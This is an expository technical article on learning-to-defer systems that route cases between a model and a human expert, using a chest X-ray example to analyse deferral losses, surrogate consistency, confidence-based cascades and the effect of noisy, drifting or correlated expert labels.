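# Robustness of human–AI deferral when expert judgements are noisy, biased or adversarially manipulated

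## How deferral works and where the expert's judgement enters

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that studies how to divide decisions between a model and a human expert, with one or the other giving the final answer in each case. A deferral system consists of a model, one or more experts, and a deferral rule that sends each case to the model or to an expert. Papers also call this rule a rejector or a router. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced the name "learning to defer" and ran early experiments with simulated biased experts. Deferral helps only if the expert is about as reliable as the system has learned to predict.

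*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a chest X-ray service. A model estimates from each film the probability that the patient has pneumonia. The deferral rule then either accepts the model's answer or sends the film to a radiologist. The radiologist reads the film and gives the final answer, often with information that the model lacks, such as the patient's history.

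### The deferral loss and the optimal rule

Write $x$ for the film, $y$ for the reference label (the answer that counts as correct), $h(x)$ for the model's answer and $m$ for the radiologist's. The deferral rule $r(x)$ equals 0 when the model keeps the film and 1 when the film goes to the radiologist. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define the 0-1 deferral loss as

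$$L_{0\text{-}1}(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]\;\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0]\;+\;\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\;\mathbb{1}[r(x)=1]\,\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The loss on a single film is therefore 1 if the final answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. A mistake by the party that did not answer does not add to the loss. The average loss over all films is the error rate of the whole system.

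The best possible rule follows from comparing two error probabilities. Let $\eta_k(x)$ be the probability that label $k$ is correct for a film like $x$, and let $a(x)=P(m=y\mid x)$ be the expert accuracy on such films. If the model keeps the film and gives the likeliest label, the system errs with probability $1-\max_k \eta_k(x)$. If the film goes to the radiologist, the system errs with probability $1-a(x)$. So the optimal rule defers exactly when

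$$a(x)\;\geq\;\max_k \eta_k(x).$$

In practice, both sides of this inequality are unknown and have to be estimated. The model's highest class probability is the estimate for the right-hand side, and the estimate for the left comes from the radiologist's past work.

For example, the model's highest probability on film A might be 0.80, while the radiologist reads films of this kind correctly 90 per cent of the time. Deferring halves the chance of error, from 0.20 to 0.10. On film B the model's highest probability is only 0.60, but the radiologist is right on such films just 55 per cent of the time, so the optimal rule leaves film B with the model. However unsure the model is, deferral is justified only if the radiologist is at least as likely to be right on that film.

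$a(x)$ depends only on the film, because the deferral rule has to operate before the radiologist opens the case and without access to the patient's history. It is therefore the radiologist's accuracy averaged over any information the radiologist may have that the model lacks.

Deferral rules commonly account for the cost of consulting the expert or limit how many cases the expert sees. Because a radiologist's time costs money, *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) adds a consultation cost $c$, and the rule defers only when the expert's expected advantage is at least $c$. With $c=0.15$, film A stays with the model, because the radiologist's advantage is only 0.10. A hospital can also fix the coverage, the share of films that the model handles itself, and send the radiologist only the films where the expected advantage is largest. When several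 radiologists are available, the rule in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's best class probability with the accuracy of the best radiologist for that film.

### Deferral and simple abstention

In an older line of work, a model may abstain at a fixed penalty, and the objective does not depend on what happens to the case afterwards. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a present-day example, the radiology benchmark RadLE 2.0. A confident correct diagnosis earns full points, a confident wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero, regardless of how accurate the radiologist who would take over is on that kind of case.

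With a fixed penalty $c$ for abstaining, the best policy is to answer only when the model's confidence is at least $1-c$. With $c=0.3$, the model answers film A and abstains on film B, even though the radiologist would do better than the model on A and worse on B.

Madras and colleagues proved that abstention is the special case of deferral in which the expert's loss is the same on every case. That constant loss merges with the penalty for passing, which turns the deferral objective into the abstention objective. Unlike an abstention rule, a deferral rule depends on an estimate of the expert, so errors in that estimate can corrupt it.

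### The softmax surrogate

The deferral loss is hard to train on directly because it counts errors. A small change in a model's parameters usually leaves the count unchanged, and a slightly larger one can make it jump, so gradient descent, the standard training method, has no slope to follow. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function used in place of the error count.

The softmax surrogate of Mozannar and Sontag treats deferral as one more label. A network produces a score $g_k(x)$ for each ordinary label and a further score $g_\perp(x)$ for "defer". In the pneumonia task that makes three scores. The softmax function turns them into positive shares that add up to 1:

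$$q_k(x)=\frac{e^{g_k(x)}}{\sum_{j} e^{g_j(x)}},$$

where the sum runs over all the labels and "defer". The loss on one training film is

$$L_{CE}=-\log q_y(x)\;-\;\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log q_\perp(x).$$

The first term is cross-entropy, the usual training loss for a classifier, which shrinks as the share of the correct label grows. The second term shrinks as the share of "defer" grows, but its indicator is nonzero only for films that the radiologist read correctly. For those films, increasing either share lowers the loss, but both must fit within the same total of 1. For films that the radiologist misread, only the first term applies, and any share given to "defer" leaves less for the correct label. After training, the system defers whenever $g_\perp(x)$ is at least as large as the highest label score.

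Mozannar and Sontag also give a version that multiplies the first term by a weight $\alpha$ for films the radiologist read correctly. The formula above is the case $\alpha=1$, and with $\alpha=0$ the model is no longer trained to classify those films, so it concentrates on the ones the radiologist misread.

The radiologist's answer enters this loss only through the indicator $\mathbb{1}[m=y]$, so it makes no difference which wrong answer the radiologist gave. A misread film and a wrong reference label also have the same effect on the loss, because in both cases $m \neq y$ and the second term disappears.

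### What consistency promises

Averaged over many films like $x$, the softmax surrogate becomes $-\sum_k \eta_k(x)\log q_k(x)-a(x)\log q_\perp(x)$. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the shares that minimise it:

$$q_k(x)=\frac{\eta_k(x)}{1+a(x)},\qquad q_\perp(x)=\frac{a(x)}{1+a(x)}.$$

The shares have the same denominator, so comparing the "defer" share with the largest label share is equivalent to comparing $a(x)$ with $\max_k\eta_k(x)$, as in the optimal rule. For film A, the shares are about 0.42 for pneumonia, 0.11 for no pneumonia and 0.47 for "defer", so the film goes to the radiologist.

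A surrogate loss is consistent if minimising it fully also yields the best possible deferral rule. Consistency is a sensible minimum requirement, but Mozannar and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds only when training can choose among all possible functions. A real network or a linear model can represent only some functions, and the one that minimises the surrogate may not be the one that minimises the deferral loss.

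A different guarantee, realizable consistency, deals with restricted families. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) define it to mean that if the family contains a solution with no errors, minimising the surrogate within the family finds such a solution. A noisy expert can break this condition, because the system can be free of errors only if the radiologist never errs on the films that reach the queue.

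Consistency also does not determine how training behaves before the loss reaches its minimum. With several experts, the natural extension of the softmax surrogate adds one term for every expert who was right. Montreuil and colleagues calculate that a film that six of eight experts read correctly carries seven times the weight it would have in an ordinary classifier, and films that most experts read correctly tend to be the easy ones.

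The most important point for robustness is that consistency is defined relative to the process that produced the training records, because $\eta_k$ and $a$ in the derivation are that process's probabilities. If the process contained wrong labels or unrepresentative answers, a consistent method converges on the best rule for the faulty records.

### One-stage and two-stage training

One-stage training learns the model and the deferral rule together, and the softmax surrogate is the standard example. This allows the model to specialise. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with a classifier that can only draw a straight line and two groups of cases, the larger of which the expert classifies perfectly. A line fitted to all the cases classifies neither group well, but one fitted only to the smaller group classifies that group well, and the system can defer the rest to the expert.

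Two-stage training, which Soen and colleagues call post-hoc, takes the model as fixed and learns only the deferral rule. *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, by Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, describes the basic form, in which developers train the classifier, then train a second model to predict whether the expert will be wrong, and defer when the classifier's predicted error is higher than the expert's. Because a fixed model may not choose the most likely label, the optimal rule here compares $a(x)$ with the model's actual probability of being right, $P(h(x)=y\mid x)$, instead of with $\max_k\eta_k(x)$.

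Two-stage training is often the only option in medicine. Diagnostic models can be large or proprietary, which makes changing their weights expensive or forbidden, as Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*. Two-stage training also suits hospitals where radiologists have read only some of the films, because the classifier can still learn from every labelled film.

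The training method determines which parts of the system errors in the expert's record can affect. In two-stage training, bad data about the radiologist can cause films to be wrongly assigned to the model or the radiologist, but cannot change the model's own answers. In one-stage training, bad data can affect both the assignment of films and the model's answers.

### Four points of entry

Expert judgement enters a deferral system at four points. The most visible is when a radiologist, for example, reads a deferred film.

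Before deployment, the system needs the radiologist's past answers to estimate $a(x)$. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, object that learning to defer requires a human answer on every training case, which is often unfeasible. Sun and colleagues had readings of 324 chest X-rays by up to ten radiologists, but pooled them into a single "meta-expert" because a different mix of radiologists had read each film. The meta-expert therefore matches no particular radiologist on duty. Punzi and colleagues note more generally that the expert who takes the live cases is rarely the one who supplied the training answers. In much of the literature, the expert is a simulation or a larger model rather than a person.

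Expert judgement also enters through the reference labels, which in radiology usually come from other radiologists. Mozannar and colleagues separate the two roles. The label could be a consensus of three or more radiologists, and the expert is one radiologist who took no part in it. Real datasets don't always follow this arrangement. CheXpert, a public collection of more than 224,000 chest X-rays that many deferral experiments use, has training labels that software extracted from written radiology reports. *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026) describes a dataset for which a language model proposed the labels. Three radiologists per study, from a team of 17, then independently marked whether they agreed with all of the labels, agreed mostly, or disagreed. They saw the images and the proposed labels but not the original reports.

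In some systems, the experts who receive deferred cases also supply the training labels, an arrangement Punzi and colleagues describe as a closed pipeline. In the extreme case, one radiologist writes both $m$ and $y$ in a single reading, so the two always agree and the estimated expert accuracy is 100 per cent regardless of the radiologist's true accuracy.

The expert's judgement enters at a third point when the expert reads a film that the deployed system has deferred. That reading goes into the patient's record as the system's output, and nothing in the basic design checks it.

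In systems that keep learning during use, feedback is the fourth point where the expert's judgement enters. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers a language model whose response rule stays fixed while its deferral rule updates from human feedback. That feedback arrives late and exists only for cases the system deferred. In the X-ray service, a film the model keeps therefore produces no new evidence about the radiologist, so current routing determines which cases the deferral rule can later learn from.

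### Four kinds of fault

An expert's answers can go wrong in four ways that call for different treatment.

Random error is the simplest to describe. The radiologist errs on films of a given kind with probability $1-a(x)$, and nothing else about the film or the day predicts which films will be misread.

Systematic bias means that the errors follow a pattern. They may cluster on one type of patient or lean towards one answer, as when a radiologist reports pneumonia too readily. In one version of the simulated radiologist that Mozannar and Sontag built for CheXpert, the expert is always right on films that show support devices, such as tubes or pacemakers, and right 70 per cent of the time on all others. Across the whole collection these errors are systematic, because they all fall on films without a device, but within that group they are random. Whether an error counts as bias therefore depends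 partly on which features of the case one looks at.

Expert drift is a change in the expert's accuracy over time, such as a decline from fatigue or an improvement from practice, so accuracy becomes $a_t(x)$ instead of $a(x)$. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) simulates a radiologist over a five-day working week. At step $t$, the simulated expert answers each of the 14 CheXpert findings correctly with probability $a_t$ and flips the label otherwise. The errors at each step are random, so this expert combines two faults, random error and drift.

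Deliberate manipulation differs from the other three because somebody chooses the errors to bring about an outcome. Unlike a tired radiologist, an adversary can select the films on which a mistake would do the most damage. The adversary can also adapt once the defenders change the rule.

"Manipulation" can mean falsifying the expert's answer $m$, the input $x$ or the stored records. The answer is false when the radiologist lies or takes a bribe, or when an impostor uses the radiologist's account. The input is false when an attacker alters the pixels of a film so that the deferral rule sends it to the wrong place, even though the radiologist may be honest and skilled. Montreuil's *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* develops a framework for attacks of this type and defences against them. In the third case, which researchers call poisoning, someone falsifies the stored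 history of films, labels and answers, while the current film and the radiologist's live answer are genuine. The system then works from a false estimate of how good the radiologist is.

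## How an expert's errors reach the final decision

A deferral system can be reliable even if its expert makes many mistakes. If the system has measured the expert's accuracy correctly and that accuracy does not change, the optimal rule accounts for the mistakes by sending the expert only the cases on which the expert is still the better choice. Decisions get worse when the system misjudges the expert or the model badly enough to send a case to the wrong one.

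### The cost of a wrong comparison

On a given case, the expert is right with probability $a$ and the model with probability $p$. The best deferral rule picks whichever is more likely to be right, so its accuracy is the average of $\max(a,p)$ over all cases. This is at least as high as the accuracy of either one alone. For example, a radiologist who guesses on every film receives no films, provided that the model does better than guessing on each one.

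Now suppose that the rule sends one case the wrong way. The chance of a correct final answer drops from the larger of $a$ and $p$ to the smaller, a loss of $|a-p|$. Cases that go the right way lose nothing. The excess error, meaning the amount by which the system's error rate exceeds that of the best rule, is therefore

$$\text{excess error}=\mathbb{E}\big[\,|a-p|\;\mathbb{1}[\text{the case goes the wrong way}]\,\big].$$

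*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this identity that includes a consultation cost $c$, with $a-c$ in place of $a$. It covers cascades, in which a small model passes cases to a larger one, but the mathematics is the same, with the larger model as the expert.

A real rule has only estimates, $\hat a$ and $\hat p$, and defers when $\hat a\geq\hat p$. Suppose the expert is in fact better on some case, so $a>p$, but the rule keeps the case because $\hat a<\hat p$. The true gap splits into three parts:

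$$a-p=(a-\hat a)+(\hat a-\hat p)+(\hat p-p).$$

The middle part is negative, so the gap is smaller than the sum of the other two, which is at most $|\hat a-a|+|\hat p-p|$. The same argument works with the roles reversed, when the rule defers a case that the model should have kept. It follows that

$$\text{excess error}\;\leq\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\hat a-a|+|\hat p-p|\,\big].$$

The bound covers the worst case, and many estimation errors don't reduce accuracy. For film A, the model's accuracy is 0.80 and the radiologist's is 0.90. If the system estimates the radiologist's accuracy at 0.82, the estimate is off by 0.08 but the film still goes to the radiologist. If the estimate is 0.78, the film stays with the model, and expected accuracy is 0.10 lower than if the radiologist had read it.

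Overestimating the expert can make the result worse than using the model alone. Underestimating the expert cannot do this if the system knows $p$, because the extra cases go to the model.

Jitkrittum and colleagues bound the excess error of a rule that learns the difference $a-p$ from held-out records. Part of their bound depends on whether the chosen family of functions can represent the true difference, and more data does not reduce that part. The rest shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of records, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many records. Mozannar and Sontag prove a bound for learning the model and the rule together, and one of its terms depends on how many records the expert got wrong. If a radiologist misreads 5 per cent of 1,000 films, there are only 50 mistakes from which to learn which films the radiologist tends to misread.

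### An example with two groups of cases

Suppose 60 per cent of cases are easy for the model, which gets them right with probability 0.95, while the expert gets them right with probability 0.85. On the other 40 per cent the model's accuracy is 0.70 and the expert's is 0.90. The optimal rule keeps the easy group and defers the hard one, and the system scores

$$0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.90=0.93.$$

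The model alone would score 0.85 and the expert alone 0.87. The table shows the effect of changing the expert while the rule stays fixed. In the last row, the expert stays the same but the system underestimates them.

| Situation | System accuracy | Best achievable | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert performs as measured | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Expert falls to 0.60 on the easy group | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 |
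| Expert falls to 0.70 on the hard group | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Expert falls to 0.60 on the hard group | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| Expert is always wrong on the hard group | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| System puts the expert at 0.65 on the hard group (true value 0.90) | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.08 |

When the expert's accuracy on the hard group falls from 0.90 to 0.70, the system's accuracy drops by eight points. No deferral rule could have avoided that loss, because the expert is then exactly as accurate as the model on that group. Below 0.70, the frozen rule makes the system less accurate than it would be with deferral switched off. The system's accuracy is 0.81 when the expert is right on 60% of the hard group, and 0.57 when the expert is always wrong on it.

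A rule that accounted for the change would send the hard group back to the model and score 0.85. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* derives this correction for an expert whose accuracy varies over time, for example through fatigue. The comparison is the same, except that it uses the expert's current accuracy.

The second row shows that even a steep drop in the expert's accuracy on easy cases has no effect on the final decisions. On hard cases, each point of accuracy the expert loses lowers the system's accuracy by 0.4 points. The model offers little protection against these errors because the system defers the cases on which the model is weak. A disagreement between model and expert on those cases is therefore poor evidence that the expert is wrong.

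Cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people as well, so an expert's overall accuracy tends to overstate their accuracy on the cases a model defers. Mozannar and Sontag tested this with human answers to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Fifty crowdworkers had labelled each of the 10,000 test photographs, and the simulated expert drew one of their answers at random. This expert was right on 95.2 per cent of all photographs, ranging from about 91 per cent on cats to 98 per cent on horses. It was right on 93.2, 92.8 and 90.9 per cent of the photographs that three different methods deferred to it. The third method's system scored 95.1 per cent overall, no better than sending every photograph to the expert.

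### Simulated experts on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag also tested an expert who is very bad, but predictably so. On CIFAR-10 they simulated an expert who is always right on the first $k$ classes and guesses uniformly among all ten classes on the rest. Their classifier scored 90.5 per cent on its own. They had deliberately weakened it, with a smaller network and no data augmentation (extra training images made by altering the originals), because a well-tuned version could reach about 96 per cent. The table gives their results for the softmax surrogate. The second and last columns follow from the expert's design.

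| Classes the expert knows ($k$) | Expert accuracy on all images | System accuracy | Expert accuracy on deferred images | Deferred images on which the expert guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 90.4% | 73.7% | 29% |
| 3 | 37% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 29% |
| 5 | 55% | 93.4% | 88.8% | 12% |
| 7 | 73% | 96.5% | 96.7% | 4% |
| 9 | 91% | 97.7% | 98.7% | 1% |

With an expert who was wrong four times out of five, the system was about as accurate as the classifier alone. An expert who was right only 55 per cent of the time, far less often than the classifier, raised accuracy by three percentage points. The last column counts images from classes that the expert did not know. The rule sends some of these to the expert because it has to infer the class from the image.

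Results on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, were similar but with smaller margins. The simulated expert was right 94 per cent of the time on the first $k$ classes and guessed on the others. The classifier alone scored 79.3 per cent, while the system scored 83.8 per cent with $k=50$ and 78.7 per cent with $k=10$, slightly below the classifier alone. With $k=10$, the system deferred about 11 per cent of the images to the expert, who got fewer than half of them right. Deferring the wrong images may not explain the whole shortfall, since one-stage training also changes the classifier.

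The same experiments include a clear case of misjudging the model. Mozannar and Sontag adapted an earlier loss from Madras and colleagues, which weighs the model's training loss against the expert's. By the end of training, the network fitted its training images perfectly and its loss was zero, while the expert's loss had not changed. For every $k$ below 8, the system almost never deferred and scored 90.4 per cent, even when the expert knew seven of the ten classes. In terms of the bound, $\hat p$ was close to 1 on every training image, while $p$ on new images was about 0.90.

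Scarce data caused a similar error in a method that trains one network to classify and another to predict the expert's mistakes. With 2,000 training images and $k=5$, this method kept 73 per cent of the test images instead of deferring them to the expert, but classified only 59 per cent of those correctly. The softmax surrogate kept 36 per cent, and its overall accuracy was 70.1 per cent, compared with 62.3 per cent for the two-network method.

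In all these experiments, the expert behaves the same way in testing as in training, and the reference labels are sound. The results therefore support the claim that a system can tolerate stable expert error, but the experiments don't cover experts whose behaviour changes after training.

### Deferring on the model's confidence alone

The simplest deferral rule takes no account of how accurate the expert is. Like the abstention rule described earlier, it uses only the model's confidence, and it passes the expert every case for which that confidence is below a threshold. Jitkrittum and colleagues investigated why this often works so well. They found that the rule gives the best possible accuracy at every level of coverage if ranking the cases by $p$ gives the same order as ranking them by $p-a$. This condition holds whenever the expert is equally accurate on all cases.

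Films A and B violate the condition. A confidence rule defers B first because the model's confidence is lower for B, although deferring to the radiologist improves the decision only for A.

Mozannar and Sontag found the same pattern with simulated radiologists on CheXpert. A confidence rule did worse than a method that also modelled the radiologist when the radiologist's accuracy differed between films with and without support devices. The two performed equally well only when the radiologist was right 70 per cent of the time on every film.

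Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three settings in which deferring on confidence alone fails, one of which is when the expert is a specialist. They trained a general classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their expert was a larger network trained on all of the dog photographs but only a small fraction of the others. The general classifier had low confidence on many photographs of things other than dogs, and the confidence rule sent these to the dog specialist.

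Soen and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with a specialist that had trained on 4 per cent of the non-dog photographs. The general classifier scored 67.6 per cent over all photographs and the specialist 43.1 per cent. When the rule had to defer three quarters of the photographs, choosing them by confidence gave 48.3 per cent, less than the 49.2 per cent from choosing at random. At a deferral rate of 25 per cent, confidence beat random choice by 63.7 to 61.5 per cent, but every method they tried scored below the general classifier alone. A fixed deferral quota can lower accuracy even when the ranking is good. Only about 12 per cent of ImageNet's classes are dogs, so a quota of 25 per cent forces the rule to send the specialist more non-dogs than dogs.

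Confidence also fails when labels are noisy. Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 of the CIFAR-100 classes and trained both networks on the result. The small network was unsure about those classes, so the confidence rule passed them on, but the large network had learned from the same labels and did no better. The rule used up its deferral budget on cases that nobody could get right. (How wrong reference labels distort the training of the rule itself is the subject of the next section.)

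The third setting is distribution shift, in which live cases differ from the training data. In one experiment, some CIFAR-100 classes had 500 training images each and the rest had 50, while the test images covered all classes equally. The larger network performed better on the rare classes, but a deferral rule based only on the smaller network's confidence cannot take this into account.

*Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann, 2026) measured how degraded images affect a cascade in which a small network defers to a large one whenever its confidence is below 0.7. With mild noise on CIFAR-10, the large network was still right on 84 per cent of images and the small one on 67 per cent, but the small network's confidence became a poor guide to when it should defer. A score for routing quality, on which random routing gets 0 and ideal routing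 1, dropped from 0.69 on clean images to about 0.35 under noise. Better routing could have recovered about 19 points of accuracy. On CIFAR-100 under severe noise, both networks fell to around 10 per cent or less, so no deferral rule could have helped.

Mitra and colleagues also degraded CIFAR-10 images gradually over 30 frames. Accuracy fell from 92 per cent to between 80 and 85 per cent. The deferral rate should have risen in response, but it dropped from about 50 per cent to between 34 and 39 per cent. The system's predictions also became steadier from frame to frame, so an operator who watched only for erratic output would have missed the problem.

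Language models show the same weakness. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), a chain of models, starting with the strongest, checks generated text for false statements. Each model passes the items it is least confident about to the next. For three types of error, accuracy peaked when the first model passed on 20 to 30 per cent of items, and declined when it passed on more. For another type, every deferral rate tested lowered accuracy.

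### Learning the expert's advantage

The remedy is to estimate how much better the expert would be than the model, rather than how unsure the model is. After both networks are fixed, Jitkrittum and colleagues score each held-out record 1 if only the expert was right, −1 if only the model was right and 0 otherwise, then train a small network to predict that score. The system defers when the predicted score exceeds the consultation cost. This method outperformed deferral based on the model's confidence in all three problem settings.

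*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) sorts validation cases into bins by the small model's confidence, estimates the large model's average advantage in each bin, and lets the small model handle the cases in the bins where that advantage is smallest. This corrects the ranking of cases when low confidence does not coincide with a large advantage. But the rule uses only the confidence score, so it treats a dog and a teapot alike if the small model is equally unsure about both.

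*Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) splits the model's expected loss into a part that a better predictor could remove and a part that no predictor could. When a case's loss is mostly irreducible, the method abstains instead of deferring, which addresses the waste under noisy labels. However, it assumes that the fallback is better than the model everywhere, which rules out specialists and is a strong assumption about any human expert.

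Soen and colleagues turn the comparison into a weighted classification task. Each record enters the training data twice, once for the model and once for the expert, and the weight of each entry falls exponentially with that party's loss. In one version, a correct answer has weight 1 and a wrong answer about 0.14. A small network learns to distinguish the model's entries from the expert's, and its score estimates the ratio of the model's average weight to the expert's. That ratio is about 0.91 for film A and 1.07 for film B, so film A is deferred to the radiologist before film B. An operator can change the deferral rate by moving the threshold, without retraining.

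With the 4 per cent dog specialist and half of the photographs deferred, this method scored 61.6 per cent, compared with 56.9 for deferral by confidence and 61.2 for the rule that predicts who will be right. With an expert trained on all of ImageNet, at the same deferral rate, both learned rules scored 71.0 per cent and confidence scored 70.9. Modelling the expert helped a lot when the expert's skill was uneven and hardly at all otherwise.

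Learned rules can also fail. On a set of tissue images with a specialist in tumour-related classes, the rule that predicts who will be right scored 85.0 per cent at a deferral rate of 20 per cent, no better than the model alone, while one version of Soen and colleagues' method scored 87.1. Jitkrittum and colleagues had already found that the older rule overfit by memorising its training records, even though its network had only two small hidden layers. They also point out that if none of the rule's inputs predict the expert's errors, the best estimate of $a$ is a constant, and the method reduces to deferring based on the model's confidence.

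In these tests, Soen and colleagues corrupted only the data used to train the model and the expert, and left the records used to train the deferral rule clean. Their results therefore concern experts whose performance is uneven but accurately recorded, which limits the conclusions they support about robustness.

### Low-noise bounds and close contests

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) prove stronger guarantees for deferral under "low-noise assumptions". In this branch of learning theory, noise means close contests between the available options. It does not mean corrupted answers or wrong labels. With a fixed model and one expert, the margin of a case is the gap $|a-p|$, and the assumption limits how many cases have a small one:

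$$P\big(|a-p|\leq t\big)\;\leq\;B\,t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}\qquad\text{for every }t>0,$$

for some constant $B>0$ and some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the weight in the softmax surrogate.) At $\alpha=0$ the right-hand side is just the constant $B$, and the condition may exclude nothing. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, very close contests disappear.

This helps because it limits the excess error. If the estimates of $a$ and $p$ are off by at most $\varepsilon$ in total, only cases with a gap of $\varepsilon$ or less can be assigned wrongly, and each adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the error. The excess error is then at most $\varepsilon\,P(|a-p|\leq\varepsilon)$, which under the assumption is at most $B\,\varepsilon^{1/(1-\alpha)}$. With $\alpha=0.5$, halving the estimation error divides this limit by four.

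Mao and colleagues prove a corresponding result for training with a surrogate loss. For many smooth surrogates, the usual guarantee bounds excess error by a constant times the square root of the distance between the surrogate loss and its minimum. Under the low-noise assumption, the exponent rises from $1/2$ to $1/(2-\alpha)$, and the bound becomes linear as $\alpha\to1$. Ignoring constants, if training stops 0.01 above the minimum, the bound is 0.10 for $\alpha=0$, about 0.05 for $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.01 as $\alpha\to1$. The result requires that the family of rules contain one as good as the best possible rule.

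Under this definition, a very poor expert can produce a low-noise problem. In the two-group example the gaps are 0.10 and 0.20. When the expert's accuracy on the hard group falls to 0.60, the gap there is 0.10, and if the expert is always wrong, it widens to 0.70. A model and an expert who are each right on 99 per cent of every kind of case are always tied, which is the noisiest situation the definition allows, even though choosing either one gives the same accuracy. The bounds also do not help the frozen rule when the expert drops to 0.60, because its estimate of the expert's accuracy is then off by 0.30, three times the gap.

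## Training when the labels are wrong

The experiments described so far measured the expert and the model against sound reference labels. In practice, the reference label is often another person's opinion, and a wrong label distorts both accuracies that the deferral rule compares. The harm depends largely on whether the label errors are related to the expert's errors.

### Labels that flip at random

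Take a task with two possible answers, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia. Write $y$ for the true answer and $\tilde y$ for the reference label in the records. With some probability $\varepsilon$ below 0.5, the recorded label is wrong, independently of the film, the expert's answer and the model's answer. The expert then agrees with the label either because both are right, with probability $(1-\varepsilon)a$, or because both are wrong, with probability $\varepsilon(1-a)$. (When there are only two answers, two wrong answers always match.) The expert's measured accuracy is therefore

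$$\tilde a=(1-\varepsilon)a+\varepsilon(1-a)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)a.$$

The same argument gives $\tilde p=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)p$ for the model. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, states this relation in terms of error rates and traces it to work by Angluin and Laird in 1988. Subtracting one accuracy from the other gives

$$\tilde a-\tilde p=(1-2\varepsilon)(a-p).$$

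The factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is positive, so whichever of the two is more accurate still looks more accurate. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, the radiologist's accuracy on film A appears to be 0.74 instead of 0.90, and the model's 0.68 instead of 0.80. On film B, the radiologist appears to be 0.53 accurate and the model 0.56. Film A still goes to the radiologist and film B stays with the model. If consulting the expert carries no penalty, the softmax surrogate's consistency guarantee still holds under this kind of noise, because the best rule for the noisy records is also the best rule for the true answers.

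The gap is smaller, though, and this matters once consultation has a cost $c$. The trained rule defers only when $(1-2\varepsilon)(a-p)\geq c$, which is the same as

$$a-p\;\geq\;\frac{c}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

With $c=0.08$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the system behaves as though a consultation cost 0.13, so it defers too little. It leaves Film A with the model, even though the radiologist's advantage of 0.10 exceeds the actual cost of 0.08. A hospital that sets a fixed coverage instead avoids this problem, because shrinking every gap by the same factor doesn't change the order of the films.

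Anyone who knows $\varepsilon$ can correct the rule by multiplying the cost by $1-2\varepsilon$. Diochnos explains how to estimate $\varepsilon$. If some classifier in the chosen family is perfect, its rate of disagreement with the noisy labels is $\varepsilon$. If even the best classifier makes mistakes, as in most of medicine, the lowest disagreement rate is only an upper limit on $\varepsilon$.

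Random flips also mean that training needs more data. In Diochnos's bound for learning a classifier, the number of records grows as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. Compared with training without flips, that is 2.8 times as many records at $\varepsilon=0.2$ and 25 times as many at $\varepsilon=0.4$. Telling the expert and the model apart also takes more data, because flips shrink the measured gap between them.

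A constant flip rate is a strong assumption. Diochnos also describes Massart noise, in which the rate $\varepsilon(x)$ varies from case to case but stays below 0.5, and notes that this is more realistic when people find some cases harder to label than others. The noise then shrinks the advantage by a different factor in each case. If consultation is free, the comparison on any single film is still correct, but the order of the films can change. A film with a large true advantage and an unreliable label can rank below one with a modest advantage and a reliable label, so fixing the coverage no longer protects the hospital from label noise.

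### Labels that repeat the expert's mistakes

The derivation needs the label's errors to be independent of the expert's. Without that assumption, the expert's measured accuracy in a two-answer task is

$$P(m=\tilde y)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,a+2\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{1}[m=y],\,\mathbb{1}[\tilde y=y]\big).$$

The covariance is positive when the expert and the label tend to be wrong on the same films. A positive covariance inflates the expert's score, and collecting more records of the same kind does not correct this.

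In the extreme case, where the expert's own answers serve as labels ($\tilde y=m$), the expert's measured accuracy is 1 on every film. On film B the radiologist is right 55 per cent of the time and the model 60 per cent. If their errors are independent, they agree 51 per cent of the time. Measured accuracy is therefore 1.00 for the radiologist and 0.51 for the model, so the system defers film B to the radiologist, who is actually less accurate. With a measured accuracy of 1, the softmax surrogate gives "defer" a share of one half on every film and divides the other half among the ordinary labels. No label can exceed the share for "defer", so the system defers every film, however poor the radiologist is.

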